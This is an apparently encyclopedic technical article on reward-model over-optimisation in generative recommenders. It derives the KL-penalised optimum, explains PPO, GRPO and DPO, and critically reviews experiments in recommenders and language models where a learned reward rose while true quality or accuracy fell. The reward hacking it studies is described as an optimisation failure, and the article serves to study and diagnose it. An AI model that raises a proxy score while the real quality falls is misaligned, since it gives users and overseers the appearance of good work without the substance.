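# Reward-model over-optimisation in recommender systems

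## Training a recommender against a learned reward

A recommender system selects the few items a user will see from a catalogue of films, songs, books or products. Most learn from records of who watched, bought or clicked what, and in what order. Some engineers now add a second stage of training, borrowed from language models. They fit a separate model, the reward model, to predict how much a user will value an item, then adjust the recommender so that its suggestions score highly with that model. This score is the learned reward. Reward-model over-optimisation, which many authors call reward hacking, occurs when training raises the learned reward while the quality it is meant to measure stays flat or falls.

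### What imitation copies

Suppose a user of a small film service has watched a heist film and a war documentary to the end, and has opened a horror film by mistake and closed it after a minute. The service has three films left to offer her: a thriller with a lurid poster, a documentary and a comedy. Of the 100 earlier users with the same viewing record, 50 went on to watch the thriller, 30 the documentary and 20 the comedy. Most of the thriller's viewers regretted watching it, and its average rating was 2 stars out of 5, while the documentary's was 4.

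A generative recommender is a sequence model that takes a user's history s and produces the identifier of the next item, much as a language model produces the next word. It assigns a probability to every item a in the catalogue, and this distribution is the policy, written π(a | s). The usual training method is behaviour cloning, also known as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adjusts the model to maximise the sum of log π(a | s) over all recorded choices. With enough data, the policy that maximises this sum matches the recorded frequencies, which here are 0.5 for the thriller, 0.3 for the documentary and 0.2 for the comedy.

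This calculation does not use the ratings. The thriller gets the highest probability because people opened it, and the horror film that our user opened by mistake counted as much in training as the heist film she enjoyed. In *Robust Post-Training for Generative Recommenders*, Chidambaram, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) justify a second stage of training on the grounds that imitation gives clickbait and accidental clicks the same importance as items people liked.

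### A model that predicts value

A reward model is trained on the feedback that imitation leaves out. Each training example contains a user's history, an item the user then encountered, and a measure of the user's response, such as a star rating or the share of the film watched. The model learns to predict that measure from the history and the item. Chidambaram and colleagues build their reward model into the recommender as a small extra output layer that predicts the reward for the title the user has just selected.

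The model can predict a rating for any item and any user history, even if the user has never encountered the item. The recommender represents each item as a list of numbers that summarises who interacted with it, and the extra layer combines this list with the user's history to predict a rating. This is useful because recorded feedback covers only items that an earlier system displayed or the user found, but it is also the obvious weak point. In the Amazon Books data that Chidambaram and colleagues use, the average user has about 14 recorded interactions in a catalogue of 695,762 books, so nearly every score the model could give that user is an extrapolation.

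Predicted ratings are only one kind of learned reward. In *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) also try a collaborative-filtering score, which comes from a conventional recommender trained on which users interacted with which items. This score measures how well an item fits past interactions, not how much anyone enjoyed it.

### The objective and its solution

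Once a reward model exists, the simplest plan would be to recommend whatever it scores highest. Most methods hold back from this and keep the new policy close to a reference policy π₀, usually the one that imitation produced. They maximise

E[r(s, a)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r(s, a) is the learned reward, E is its average over items drawn from π, and β is the KL coefficient, the weight of the penalty. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another: for each item take log(π/π₀), then average over items drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π puts its weight on items that π₀ made unlikely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety by stopping the policy from collapsing onto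 a few high-scoring outputs.

The objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. For one history, write it as a sum over items:

Σ π(a) · r(a) − β · Σ π(a) · log[π(a)/π₀(a)]

Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

Σ π(a) · { log[π(a)/π₀(a)] − r(a)/β }

Since r(a)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(a)/β), it can move inside the other logarithm, where it multiplies π₀(a). The products π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β) do not add up to one, so call their sum Z and divide by it. This defines a new distribution:

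q(a) = π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ q) − log Z. Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best policy is q, which gives each item a probability proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). Chidambaram and colleagues derive the same formula from a hard limit on the divergence, with a temperature λ in place of β.

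In the three-film example, the reward model predicts 2 stars for the thriller, 4 for the documentary and 5 for the comedy. At β = 2 the products are 0.5 · e¹ = 1.36, 0.3 · e² = 2.22 and 0.2 · e²·⁵ = 2.44. Dividing each by their sum, 6.01, gives the second row of the table below. At β = 0.5 the exponents are four times as large, and the comedy gets most of the probability.

Suppose the 5 for the comedy is a mistake. Only two of its twenty viewers rated it, both of them comedy fans, and if all twenty had rated it, the average would have been 2.5. The last two columns compare the average reward the model predicts with the average rating users would actually give.

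| Policy | Thriller | Documentary | Comedy | KL from reference | Learned reward | True rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0 | 3.20 | 2.70 |
| β = 2 | 0.226 | 0.369 | 0.405 | 0.18 | 3.95 | 2.94 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.168 | 0.827 | 1.05 | 4.82 | 2.75 |
| β near 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.61 | 5.00 | 2.50 |

The table shows a small example of over-optimisation. The learned reward rises with each row. The true rating rises at first, because the model is right about the thriller, and then falls below where it started, because the model is wrong about the comedy.

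The odds between two items under q are their old odds multiplied by exp(difference in reward/β). A reward model that overrates the whole catalogue by one star therefore leaves q unchanged, but one that overrates a single item raises that item's odds. The comedy's excess of 2.5 stars multiplies its odds by about 3.5 at β = 2, and by about 148 at β = 0.5. Multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by it, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards.

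### PPO, GRPO and DPO

Engineers can compute q directly for three films, but when there are hundreds of thousands of items and the policy is a neural network, they approach q by repeatedly adjusting the network in small steps.

Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is the older of the two common reinforcement-learning methods. The policy proposes items and the reward model scores them. A second network, the value function, estimates the expected score for each history, and an item's advantage A is its score minus this baseline. Training makes items with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, and PPO limits the size of each step. Let ρ be an item's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that proposed it. PPO maximises the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A), where clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and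 the comedy had probability 0.20 and a positive advantage, raising its probability above 0.24 doesn't increase the objective any further in that round. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes the result as a pessimistic bound on the objective without clipping. Clipping keeps the policy near its own recent version. To keep it near π₀ as well, the usual implementation subtracts β · log(π/π₀) from each reward before PPO begins.

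Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the value function. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* to avoid training a second network when training language models on mathematics. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* adds that a value function is hard to train when only the last token of an output receives a reward. GRPO draws a group of outputs for the same prompt, scores each one, subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. If the policy draws the comedy once, the documentary once and the thriller twice, with scores of 5, 4, 2 and 2, the mean is 3.25 and the advantages are about 1.35, 0.58, −0.96 and −0.96. The clipping is the same as in PPO, but the KL penalty is usually in the training loss itself, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. GRPO does not require a learned reward.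 Tan and colleagues mainly use a rule-based one, which gives 1 if the generated item is the one the user chose next and 0 otherwise, and add a term that penalises wrong items according to how likely the policy made them. Under the plain rule, one hit in a group of sixteen gets an advantage of 3.87 and each of the fifteen misses gets −0.26, however good or bad the miss was.

Direct preference optimisation, DPO, trains on pairs: for a given history, a preferred item w and a rejected item l. Rafailov and colleagues obtained it by reading the solution q backwards. If a policy π is optimal for some reward, then that reward must be β · log[π(a)/π₀(a)] plus a term, β · log Z, that is the same for every item. They combine this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption that the chance of preferring one option to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. In the difference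 the unknown Z cancels, and what remains is a loss that contains no reward model at all:

−log σ( β · log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β · log[π(l)/π₀(l)] )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The implied reward for an item is β · log[π(a)/π₀(a)], which rises as the policy gives the item more probability relative to the reference. At the start both implied rewards are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the gap between the two rewards widens. Because it depends only on this gap, DPO has its own failure modes.

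DPO is more likely to depend on a reward model in recommendation than in its original setting. People who compare two chatbot answers produce preference pairs directly, but ratings and watch times come one item at a time, so recommender teams have to construct the pairs. Chidambaram and colleagues let the policy generate two items and use a learned reward model to pick the winner, so the policy can inherit that model's errors. Other recommender teams, as Tan and colleagues describe, also use DPO but pair the item the user chose with one drawn at random or from the reference policy, which avoids this risk because no reward model is involved.

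### Scoring the recommendations

To check whether a higher learned reward means better recommendations, researchers need a measure that doesn't depend on the reward model. They usually hide the last item in each user's record, have the recommender produce a ranked list, and find the hidden item's rank. HR@K (hit rate) is the share of test cases with the hidden item in the top K. NDCG@K (normalised discounted cumulative gain) is the average score over all test cases, where a hit at rank i scores 1/log₂(i + 1), so hits nearer the top count for more.

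Suppose a recommender ranks three users' hidden items 1st, 4th and 12th. Two of the three are in the top ten, so HR@10 is 0.67. The credits are 1, 0.43 and 0, so NDCG@10 is 0.48. If the second user's item moved up to 2nd, HR@10 would stay the same and NDCG@10 would rise to 0.54.

Both measures treat the user's next recorded choice as the right answer, even if the user regretted it. On their public datasets, Chidambaram and colleagues reduce this problem by counting only test cases where the hidden item got at least 4.5 stars. Even with this filter, a good recommendation still counts as a miss if the user never came across the item.

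### How over-optimisation looked in language models

The reference experiment on over-optimisation, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), predates the recommender work and uses chatbot-style text. Finding the point at which a policy stops improving requires measuring its true quality very many times, and human judgements are expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. The researchers held back a tenth of these labels for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

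They applied the pressure in two ways. One was PPO, mostly with no KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. The curves that fitted the gold score were

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

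R is the gold score, set so that the starting policy scores zero. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. α and β are constants fitted to the data separately for each method, and this β is not the KL coefficient of the same name. α governs the early gain, and β governs how fast that gain erodes. The best-of-n curve has zero slope at its peak, d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β), so halving β doubles the peak score. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Its slope is infinite at d = 0, and it is not expected to hold there.

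Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted their results up to n = 60,000. In one of their sample questions, the proxy gave a worse answer a higher score. The question asked what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of ten answers was "a sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of a hundred was a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Single questions are noisy, though, and on this one the gold score recovered at much larger n.

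Larger proxies had a smaller β. The authors attribute most of the decline to answers unlike anything in the proxy's training data, for which its scores no longer track quality. They therefore interpret the smaller β as greater robustness to such answers. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion.

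"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also tested a KL penalty. In these runs, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty made the policy stop sooner but did not improve the gold score at any given distance, so it worked like ending the training early. The paper cautions that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. It also acknowledges a larger limitation of the setup, which is that the gold score itself comes from a model, and nothing in the experiment captures the difference between what people choose and what they want.

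### What later work kept and revised

Later studies have also found that true quality rises and then falls. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) treat this pattern as normal and write that optimising a fixed learned reward nearly always improves that reward but improves true quality only at first. The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters with DPO and two related methods and found over-optimisation in all of them, at a range of KL budgets.

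Before training, engineers usually check a reward model by testing how often it ranks held-out pairs correctly. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between this accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy, and models with similar accuracy led to quite different policies. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the policy will be good, because the test pairs come from ordinary data, while optimisation pushes the policy towards unusual cases that the reward model scores wrongly.

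Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) mainly revises this point, proposing that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. While K is small, the gain grows with √K, as in the earlier work. Once K passes log M, the gain stops growing and allowing more divergence risks over-optimisation. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the maximum gain by a factor of only about 1.4.

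Aouad and colleagues ran their test with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, and the data separated the two logarithmic forms only with the larger proxies. The evidence for logarithmic growth is therefore strong, but the exact form is less certain. The experiments selected or reweighted outputs of a fixed model, and the researchers leave human preferences and policy training to future work.

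None of these experiments involved a recommender, where the reward model has to extrapolate from a handful of interactions to a whole catalogue. Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 found the same divergence in recommenders, with the learned reward rising while accuracy or variety fell. Researchers have drawn different conclusions. Some would drop the learned reward and train on recorded feedback alone, some would keep it and correct its errors, and others would use it in production and run live tests on users to find out whether it helps. The right choice depends on whether a reward model can accurately score items a user has never encountered, whether the fault lies in the reward or in the method that optimises it, and whether accuracy on recorded data measures what users want.

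## Experiments in which the score rose and the recommendations got worse

Chidambaram and colleagues compared five training methods on four datasets and measured both the learned reward and the accuracy of the resulting policies. Three datasets are public, two of film ratings from the website MovieLens and one of book ratings from Amazon. The fourth comes from Netflix, and the paper gives only orders of magnitude for it.

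| Dataset | Users | Items | Interactions per user | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 6,040 | 3,706 | 166 | 1,530 |
| MovieLens 20M | 138,493 | 26,744 | 144 | 40,667 |
| Amazon Books | 811,227 | 695,762 | 14 | 424,271 |
| Netflix | millions | thousands | tens | thousands |

The average MovieLens 1M user has interacted with about 4.5% of the catalogue, while the average Amazon Books user has interacted with about 0.002%.

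### Five methods and two measurements

On each dataset, the team first trained HSTU, a sequence model built for large and changing catalogues, to imitate recorded choices, and trained the reward model alongside it. The imitating policy was the baseline, which the team then tried to improve on in four ways.

PPO and DPO depended on the reward model. The other two methods repeat the imitation stage without it, giving more weight to choices with a high recorded reward. Reward-weighted SFT uses the reward itself as the weight, and the paper's own method uses an exponential function of it. Training ran for 30 epochs (passes through the data) on MovieLens 1M, 12 on MovieLens 20M and 10 on Amazon Books.

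To measure the learned reward, the researchers drew ten recommendations for each of 10,000 user histories and averaged the reward model's scores. To measure accuracy on MovieLens 1M, they kept only test cases rated 4.5 stars or more, which left about one for every four users. On Netflix, they used histories with high rewards.

The paper describes PPO and DPO without giving a KL coefficient, learning rate or clipping range. Readers therefore cannot tell how strongly the KL penalty kept either policy near its starting point, or whether other settings would have avoided the results below.

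### Accuracy beside learned reward

The changes in this table are relative to plain imitation for the public datasets. For Netflix, they are relative to reward-weighted SFT because the paper gives no figures for plain imitation.

| Dataset | Method | Change in NDCG@10 | Change in learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | PPO | −76.8% | +15.8% |
| | DPO | −93.0% | −12.8% |
| | Reward-weighted SFT | +10.2% | −5.5% |
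| | Exponential weighting | +12.3% | −4.5% |
| MovieLens 20M | PPO | −33.6% | +0.4% |
| | DPO | −88.8% | +17.7% |
| | Reward-weighted SFT | +5.4% | +1.4% |
| | Exponential weighting | +9.1% | +3.3% |
| Amazon Books | PPO | −71.3% | +4.0% |
| | DPO | −97.6% | +13.5% |
| | Reward-weighted SFT | +6.4% | +1.2% |
| | Exponential weighting | +8.5% | +1.3% |
| Netflix | PPO | −4.9% | +13.4% |
| | DPO | −99.3% | +19.2% |
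| | Exponential weighting | +106.2% | +17.3% |

On MovieLens 1M, the imitating policy's top ten included the film the user went on to rate highly in about 368 of the 1,530 test cases. After PPO, it did so in about 103. Over the same training, the reward model's average predicted rating for the policy's recommendations rose from 3.87 stars to 4.48.

The result for DPO on Amazon Books was more extreme. The average predicted rating reached 4.86 out of 5, but the share of test cases with the right book in the top ten fell from 5.9% to 0.19%. Random guessing would give about 0.0014%, so the policy's recommendations were not random. But a policy that recommended the same few bestsellers to everyone would also beat random guessing. The paper reports only accuracy and average reward, not how many different books each policy recommended, so these runs cannot show whether exposure collapse accompanied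 the loss of accuracy.

The other accuracy measures also fell. On the public datasets, the smallest drop for either PPO or DPO was 18.6%, in HR@50 for PPO on MovieLens 20M.

Chidambaram and colleagues blame the reward model, which in most comparisons predicted ratings no better than simple averages did. They write that on all four datasets PPO and DPO collapsed catastrophically and achieved the highest learned rewards, but their tables support only weaker versions of both claims.

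On every dataset, either PPO or DPO has the highest learned reward, but they take the top two places only on Amazon Books. On MovieLens 1M, DPO has the lowest learned reward of all five methods. On MovieLens 20M, PPO scores below both forms of weighted imitation, and on Netflix it scores below the paper's own method.

"Catastrophic" is also too strong for PPO on Netflix, where its NDCG@10 was only 4.9% below that of reward-weighted SFT. On the public datasets, reward-weighted SFT improved NDCG@10 by between 5% and 10% over plain imitation. If the gain was similar on Netflix, PPO's policy was about as good as plain imitation at the top of the list, or slightly better. But its HR@50 was 35.7% below that of reward-weighted SFT, a gap too large for such a gain to explain. On Netflix, PPO seems to have mostly harmed the recommendations further down the list.

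### Telling over-optimisation from a failed run

If accuracy falls and the learned reward does not rise, the training may simply have failed. Five of the eight PPO and DPO runs are clear cases of over-optimisation: PPO on MovieLens 1M, DPO on MovieLens 20M, both methods on Amazon Books, and DPO on Netflix. PPO on Netflix is probably another, subject to the reservation about its baseline.

PPO on MovieLens 20M is a doubtful case of over-optimisation. Accuracy fell by a third, but the average predicted rating rose only from 3.739 to 3.755. If the policy had been exploiting errors in the reward model, the gain would probably have been larger than 0.016 stars, especially as DPO gained 0.66 stars against a reward model trained on the same data. Something else about the training may have caused most of the loss in accuracy.

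The DPO run on MovieLens 1M failed, producing the least accurate policy and also the lowest learned reward, which it was supposed to maximise. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two items in a pair, so the loss can fall while both items become less likely and probability moves to items outside the pairs. This might have happened here, but the paper does not report the probabilities needed to check.

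On Netflix, exponential weighting, one of the imitation methods, raised the learned reward by 17.3%, more than PPO did, and roughly doubled NDCG@10. On MovieLens 1M, both weighted methods improved accuracy while the learned reward fell. Neither a large rise nor a fall in the learned reward is therefore, by itself, a sign that the recommendations got worse. An engineer who always picked the policy with the highest learned reward would have chosen the least accurate policy on three of the four datasets and the second least accurate on MovieLens 1M.

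Accuracy can also fall when a policy has hardly changed. In *Exploring Forum Post Retrieval with Generative Modeling* (2026), researchers ran 1,000 steps of GRPO on a generative model that retrieves forum posts, starting from their best imitation-trained version. Accuracy fell with both ranking rewards they tried, by 2.4% in HR@10 and 1.7% in NDCG@10. The average reward stayed flat, and the KL divergence from the starting policy was below 0.006. The gentlest of the reweighted policies in the three-film example moved thirty times as far from its starting policy. The researchers conclude that the reward was too sparse to guide the policy, which is nearly the reverse of over-optimisation.

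Other disappointing results are harder to classify as over-optimisation. *Cold-Starts in Generative Recommendation* (2026) examined OneRec, a generative recommender from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, in settings where data are scarce. Adding a reinforcement-learning stage after imitation learning did not consistently help. The paper offers one possible explanation, which is that the reward, built from training data, may have encouraged the model to exploit common patterns in item identifiers. Even so, an inconsistent benefit is weaker evidence of over-optimisation than a rising score alongside falling accuracy.

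### Changing the reward and keeping the method

Chidambaram and colleagues used one reward model per dataset, so their experiments cannot show how PPO or DPO would have done with a different reward. In October 2025, Tan and colleagues changed only the reward, keeping GRPO and the rest of their training method, called ReRe, the same.

The policy was a language model with half a billion parameters that read a list of a user's recent purchases and generated the title of the next product. For each history, it produced a group of sixteen different titles, all from the real catalogue. The main comparison used Amazon's Industrial and Scientific category, with 3,685 products, 36,259 training examples and 4,533 test cases. The team repeated it on Toys and Games, which has 11,251 products.

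They compared four rewards. Two were the rule-based reward with and without its ranking penalty for likely wrong items. The third used the scores of SASRec, a conventional recommender that predicts the next item from the sequence of earlier ones. The fourth used an OpenAI embedding model to measure how similar the generated item's text was to that of the item the user chose. Semantic similarity uses no user feedback, so it is not a learned reward in the sense used so far, but it is also an imperfect stand-in for quality.

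The table includes two comparisons from the same paper. One is SASRec making recommendations itself, and the other is BIGRec, which trains the same language model by imitation.

| Reward or model | Industrial HR@10 | Industrial NDCG@10 | Toys HR@10 | Toys NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule plus ranking penalty | 0.1707 | 0.1256 | 0.1125 | 0.0762 |
| Rule alone | 0.1705 | 0.1220 | 0.1086 | 0.0733 |
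| SASRec scores | 0.0889 | 0.0414 | 0.0437 | 0.0197 |
| Semantic similarity | 0.0587 | 0.0394 | 0.0556 | 0.0307 |
| SASRec itself | 0.1088 | 0.0806 | 0.0581 | 0.0374 |
| BIGRec (imitation) | 0.1370 | 0.0997 | 0.0715 | 0.0468 |

Tan and colleagues found that replacing the rule-based reward with SASRec scores or semantic similarity cut NDCG@10 on Industrial by about two-thirds. They also plotted reward and accuracy during training, which the tables of Chidambaram and colleagues do not show. With either replacement, the reward kept rising while NDCG@10 fell, whereas the two moved together under the rule-based reward. The plots for Toys show the same contrast.

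The policies in this comparison apparently started from a language model with no earlier training on recommendations, since the results for the ranking penalty match those of the version that started from such a model. The evidence for over-optimisation is therefore the decline during training rather than the low final figures, which do not measure a fall from a good recommender. The comparison with BIGRec shows that plain imitation would have produced much better recommendations from the same data.

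The rule-based reward also had a built-in advantage because it gives a point for generating exactly the item that HR and NDCG count as correct. Reward and accuracy could therefore hardly have diverged much, except through a difference between training and test users. The reward's success shows that GRPO can train an accurate recommender in this setting, but it is weaker evidence about whether users would prefer the recommendations.

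### Why the substitute rewards may have failed

A reward based on semantic similarity to the purchased item can favour a recommendation that is never correct. Suppose a user is equally likely to buy any of three kinds of work glove next, and any two of them have a similarity of 0.6. If the policy recommends one of the three, it scores 1 a third of the time and 0.6 otherwise, an average of 0.73. If it recommends a fourth, more generic glove that the user never buys but that has a similarity of 0.8 to each of the others, it scores 0.8 every time.

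Tan and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their figures suggest that the lists contained little useful variety. On Industrial, extending the list from five items to ten added only about 8 hits across the 4,533 test cases, compared with about 119 for the rule-based policy and about 158 for the policy that used SASRec scores.

The failure with SASRec scores is more puzzling, because SASRec is a reasonable recommender. Its own NDCG@10 on Industrial is 0.0806, but the policy that learned from its scores reached 0.0414, about half. On HR@10, the policy reached 82% of SASRec's figure, so it still found the right product fairly often but placed it lower in the list.

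A policy that had fully maximised SASRec's scores should have done better. On Industrial, SASRec has an HR@3 of 0.0790 and an NDCG@3 of 0.0700. NDCG deducts about 0.37 for a hit in second place and 0.5 for a hit in third. The difference of 0.0090 between the two measures therefore means that hits in second and third place make up at most 0.0244 of the HR@3, so SASRec's first choice must have been right in at least 5.4% of cases. A policy that ranked this choice first would have an NDCG@10 of at least 0.054, even if its other nine items were useless.

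The trained policy fell short of that. If Tan and colleagues used the same SASRec model for the reward and the comparison, their policy often failed to put the highest-scoring item first for test users. Its reward rose but did not reach the maximum, so errors at the top of SASRec's ranking cannot be the whole explanation. On Toys, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 0.019, just below the policy's 0.0197, so those errors could be the whole explanation there.

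GRPO's scaling of rewards may have contributed. Under the plain rule, every item in a group of sixteen wrong items gets a reward of zero, so the policy learns nothing from the group. SASRec scores nearly always differ, and GRPO divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Three items with scores of 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 therefore get advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, the same as items with scores of 2, 12 and 22. This pushes the policy strongly towards the highest-scoring item even when the scores barely differ and every item is wrong.

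The penalty for moving away from the reference policy was also light. Tan and colleagues set the KL coefficient to 0.001 and let the reference move towards the policy during training. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026) finds the same coefficient in published systems that generate item codes and use a KL term, although those that specify a reference keep it fixed.

Tan and colleagues found a milder mismatch in S-DPO, a version of DPO that compares the chosen item with several rejected ones and uses no separate reward model. On the Industrial dataset, the gap between the implied rewards of chosen and rejected items changed differently from NDCG@10 during training. Despite this mismatch, S-DPO finished with an NDCG@10 of 0.1082, the same as D³, an imitation-trained recommender with an improved procedure for generating titles. On the Toys dataset, the reward gap and NDCG@10 agreed better,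 but accuracy changed too little to support a firm conclusion.

### SASRec scores in other training pipelines

In *MiniOneRec*, Kong, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested SASRec scores as part of the reward for a language model they had already trained by imitation to recommend items. The model generates a three-part code for each item instead of its title. They then ran GRPO for two epochs. The standard version used the rule-based reward plus a ranking penalty, and the variant replaced the penalty with scores from a frozen SASRec model.

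Kong and colleagues report that the change caused "significant degradation", though they show the size of the drop only in a chart. They suspect reward hacking and say the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. According to their description, the variant still gave one point for a correct item, which would mean that a partly rule-based reward did not prevent the problem. A SASRec score has no upper limit, so it can outweigh that point.

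This extends the ReRe result to item codes and to a starting policy trained by imitation, but it is not independent confirmation because the two papers share four authors and use the same Amazon Industrial data.

*GenRec* (2026), by a separate team from the Chinese retailer JD, also reports a rise in reward alongside a fall in accuracy. The team trained its recommender with GRPO, with and without a gating mechanism in the reward. Without the gate, the reward measures for the top 1, 10 and 50 recommendations rose by 1.8%, 5.9% and 1.2% over the imitation-trained model, while HR@50 fell from 0.7192 to 0.6975. These changes are small, and the 3% loss of accuracy is far less than the collapses on MovieLens and Amazon Books. With the gate, GRPO raised the reward for the top recommendation by 14.6% and HR@50 to 0.7248.

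## First position: train on recorded feedback, without a learned reward

PPO and DPO collapsed while training on a model's predictions about items that most users had never encountered. One response, proposed by Chidambaram and colleagues, is to train only on users' recorded ratings, watch times and choices. They argue that any method that queries a learned reward model during training inherits the model's errors, whichever optimiser it uses.

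Two methods train on recorded feedback without a learned reward. Exponential reward weighting repeats the imitation stage but gives more weight to choices the user liked. The other method keeps reinforcement learning but uses a rule-based reward, which gives the policy a point when it generates the item the user chose next.

The argument for both depends on the conditions at a large service, where the data come from past systems and engineers can't try every intermediate policy on real users during training. The textbook correction for data from a past system is inverse propensity scoring, which divides each recorded reward by the probability that the old system displayed the item. A production recommender is often too complicated to calculate that probability. When the probability is very small, a single record can outweigh the rest, since a display probability of 0.001 multiplies the recorded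 reward by 1,000. Exponential weighting needs neither these probabilities nor a reward model.

### Deriving the exponential weights

The method starts from the same penalised objective as PPO. Here the reference policy π₀ is the logging policy, the mixture of past systems and user habits that produced the record. Chidambaram and colleagues state the objective in terms of the advantage, r(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the average reward for that history. The best policy is then

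q(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp((r(s, a) − V(s))/λ)

The exponential splits into exp(r/λ) · exp(−V/λ). The second factor is the same for every item, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. This leaves the formula from the three-film example, with λ in place of β. Nobody has to estimate V, which removes one source of error.

The next step is to train a network π to match q. PPO in effect minimises KL(π ‖ q), an average over items that π itself proposes, so it needs a reward for whatever π comes up with. Exponential weighting minimises the divergence in the other direction, KL(q ‖ π), which amounts to maximising

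Σ q(a) · log π(a) = Σ π₀(a) · [q(a)/π₀(a)] · log π(a)

The right-hand side is an average over items drawn from π₀, and the recorded choices were drawn from π₀. The ratio q/π₀ equals exp(r/λ)/Z. Dropping Z leaves the training objective, the sum over recorded choices of exp(r/λ) · log π(a | s). This objective requires rewards only for items that users chose, so the method doesn't need a reward model.

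Z depends on the history, so dropping it changes how much weight each user gets in training. A user who rates everything one star higher than another gets e^(1/λ) times the weight, or 7.4 times at λ = 0.5. The best policy for each separate history is unchanged, but all users share one network, so the higher rater has more influence on it.

The idea is older than generative recommenders. Chidambaram and colleagues trace the weighting to Peters and Schaal's 2007 work on robot control, and describe their own contribution as an analysis of noisy rewards and a test at production scale.

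### What the temperature does

The temperature λ controls how much more a high rating counts than a lower one. At λ = 1, a 5-star choice has 7.4 times the weight of a 3-star choice. At λ = 0.5 the ratio is 54.6, and at λ = 4 it is 1.65. Linear reward weighting, which uses the star ratings as weights, fixes the ratio at 1.67.

Linear weights also depend on where zero falls on the rating scale. If engineers subtract the average rating first, below-average choices get negative weights, and training shifts probability from them to unrecorded items. Chidambaram and colleagues expect users to like those items less, because people tend to choose what suits them. Exponential weights avoid this problem because they are always positive.

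The three films from the earlier example show what happens as λ falls. Suppose every viewer of the thriller gave it 2 stars and every viewer of the documentary gave it 4. Only two of the comedy's twenty viewers rated it, both with 5 stars, and the unrated viewings are not used in training. The comedy's true average is still 2.5.

| λ | Thriller | Documentary | Comedy | True rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
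| No weighting | 0.610 | 0.366 | 0.024 | 2.74 |
| 4 | 0.482 | 0.477 | 0.041 | 2.97 |
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.711 | 0.129 | 3.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.657 | 0.323 | 3.47 |
| 0.25 | 0.000 | 0.216 | 0.784 | 2.82 |

A reward model that predicted 5 stars for the comedy would apply that mistake to all twenty viewings. At β = 1, the comedy would then have a probability of 0.60, and the true rating would be 2.96. Recorded feedback contains only two of these misleading ratings, so they do less damage at the same temperature, although they still outweigh the other ratings once λ is small enough.

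### Gains over imitation

Chidambaram and colleagues found the same rise and fall in real data. They trained policies at a range of temperatures on the three public datasets, and all five accuracy measures peaked at a λ of roughly 0.5 to 1. The pattern was the same whether they used the best training epoch or the last, so early stopping does not explain it.

Compared with plain imitation, exponential weighting raised HR@10 by 12.8% on MovieLens 1M, 6.7% on MovieLens 20M and 8.8% on Amazon Books. On MovieLens 1M, this means about 415 hits in 1,530 test cases instead of 368. The gains in HR@50 were smaller on the two MovieLens datasets, at 5.9% and 2.8%.

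Much of this improvement comes from using the ratings at all. Linear weighting reached about 399 hits on MovieLens 1M, which accounted for 31 of the 47 extra hits. Exponential weighting beat linear weighting by 1.9% to 3.5% on NDCG@10 on the public datasets, but the tables give no confidence intervals for these differences.

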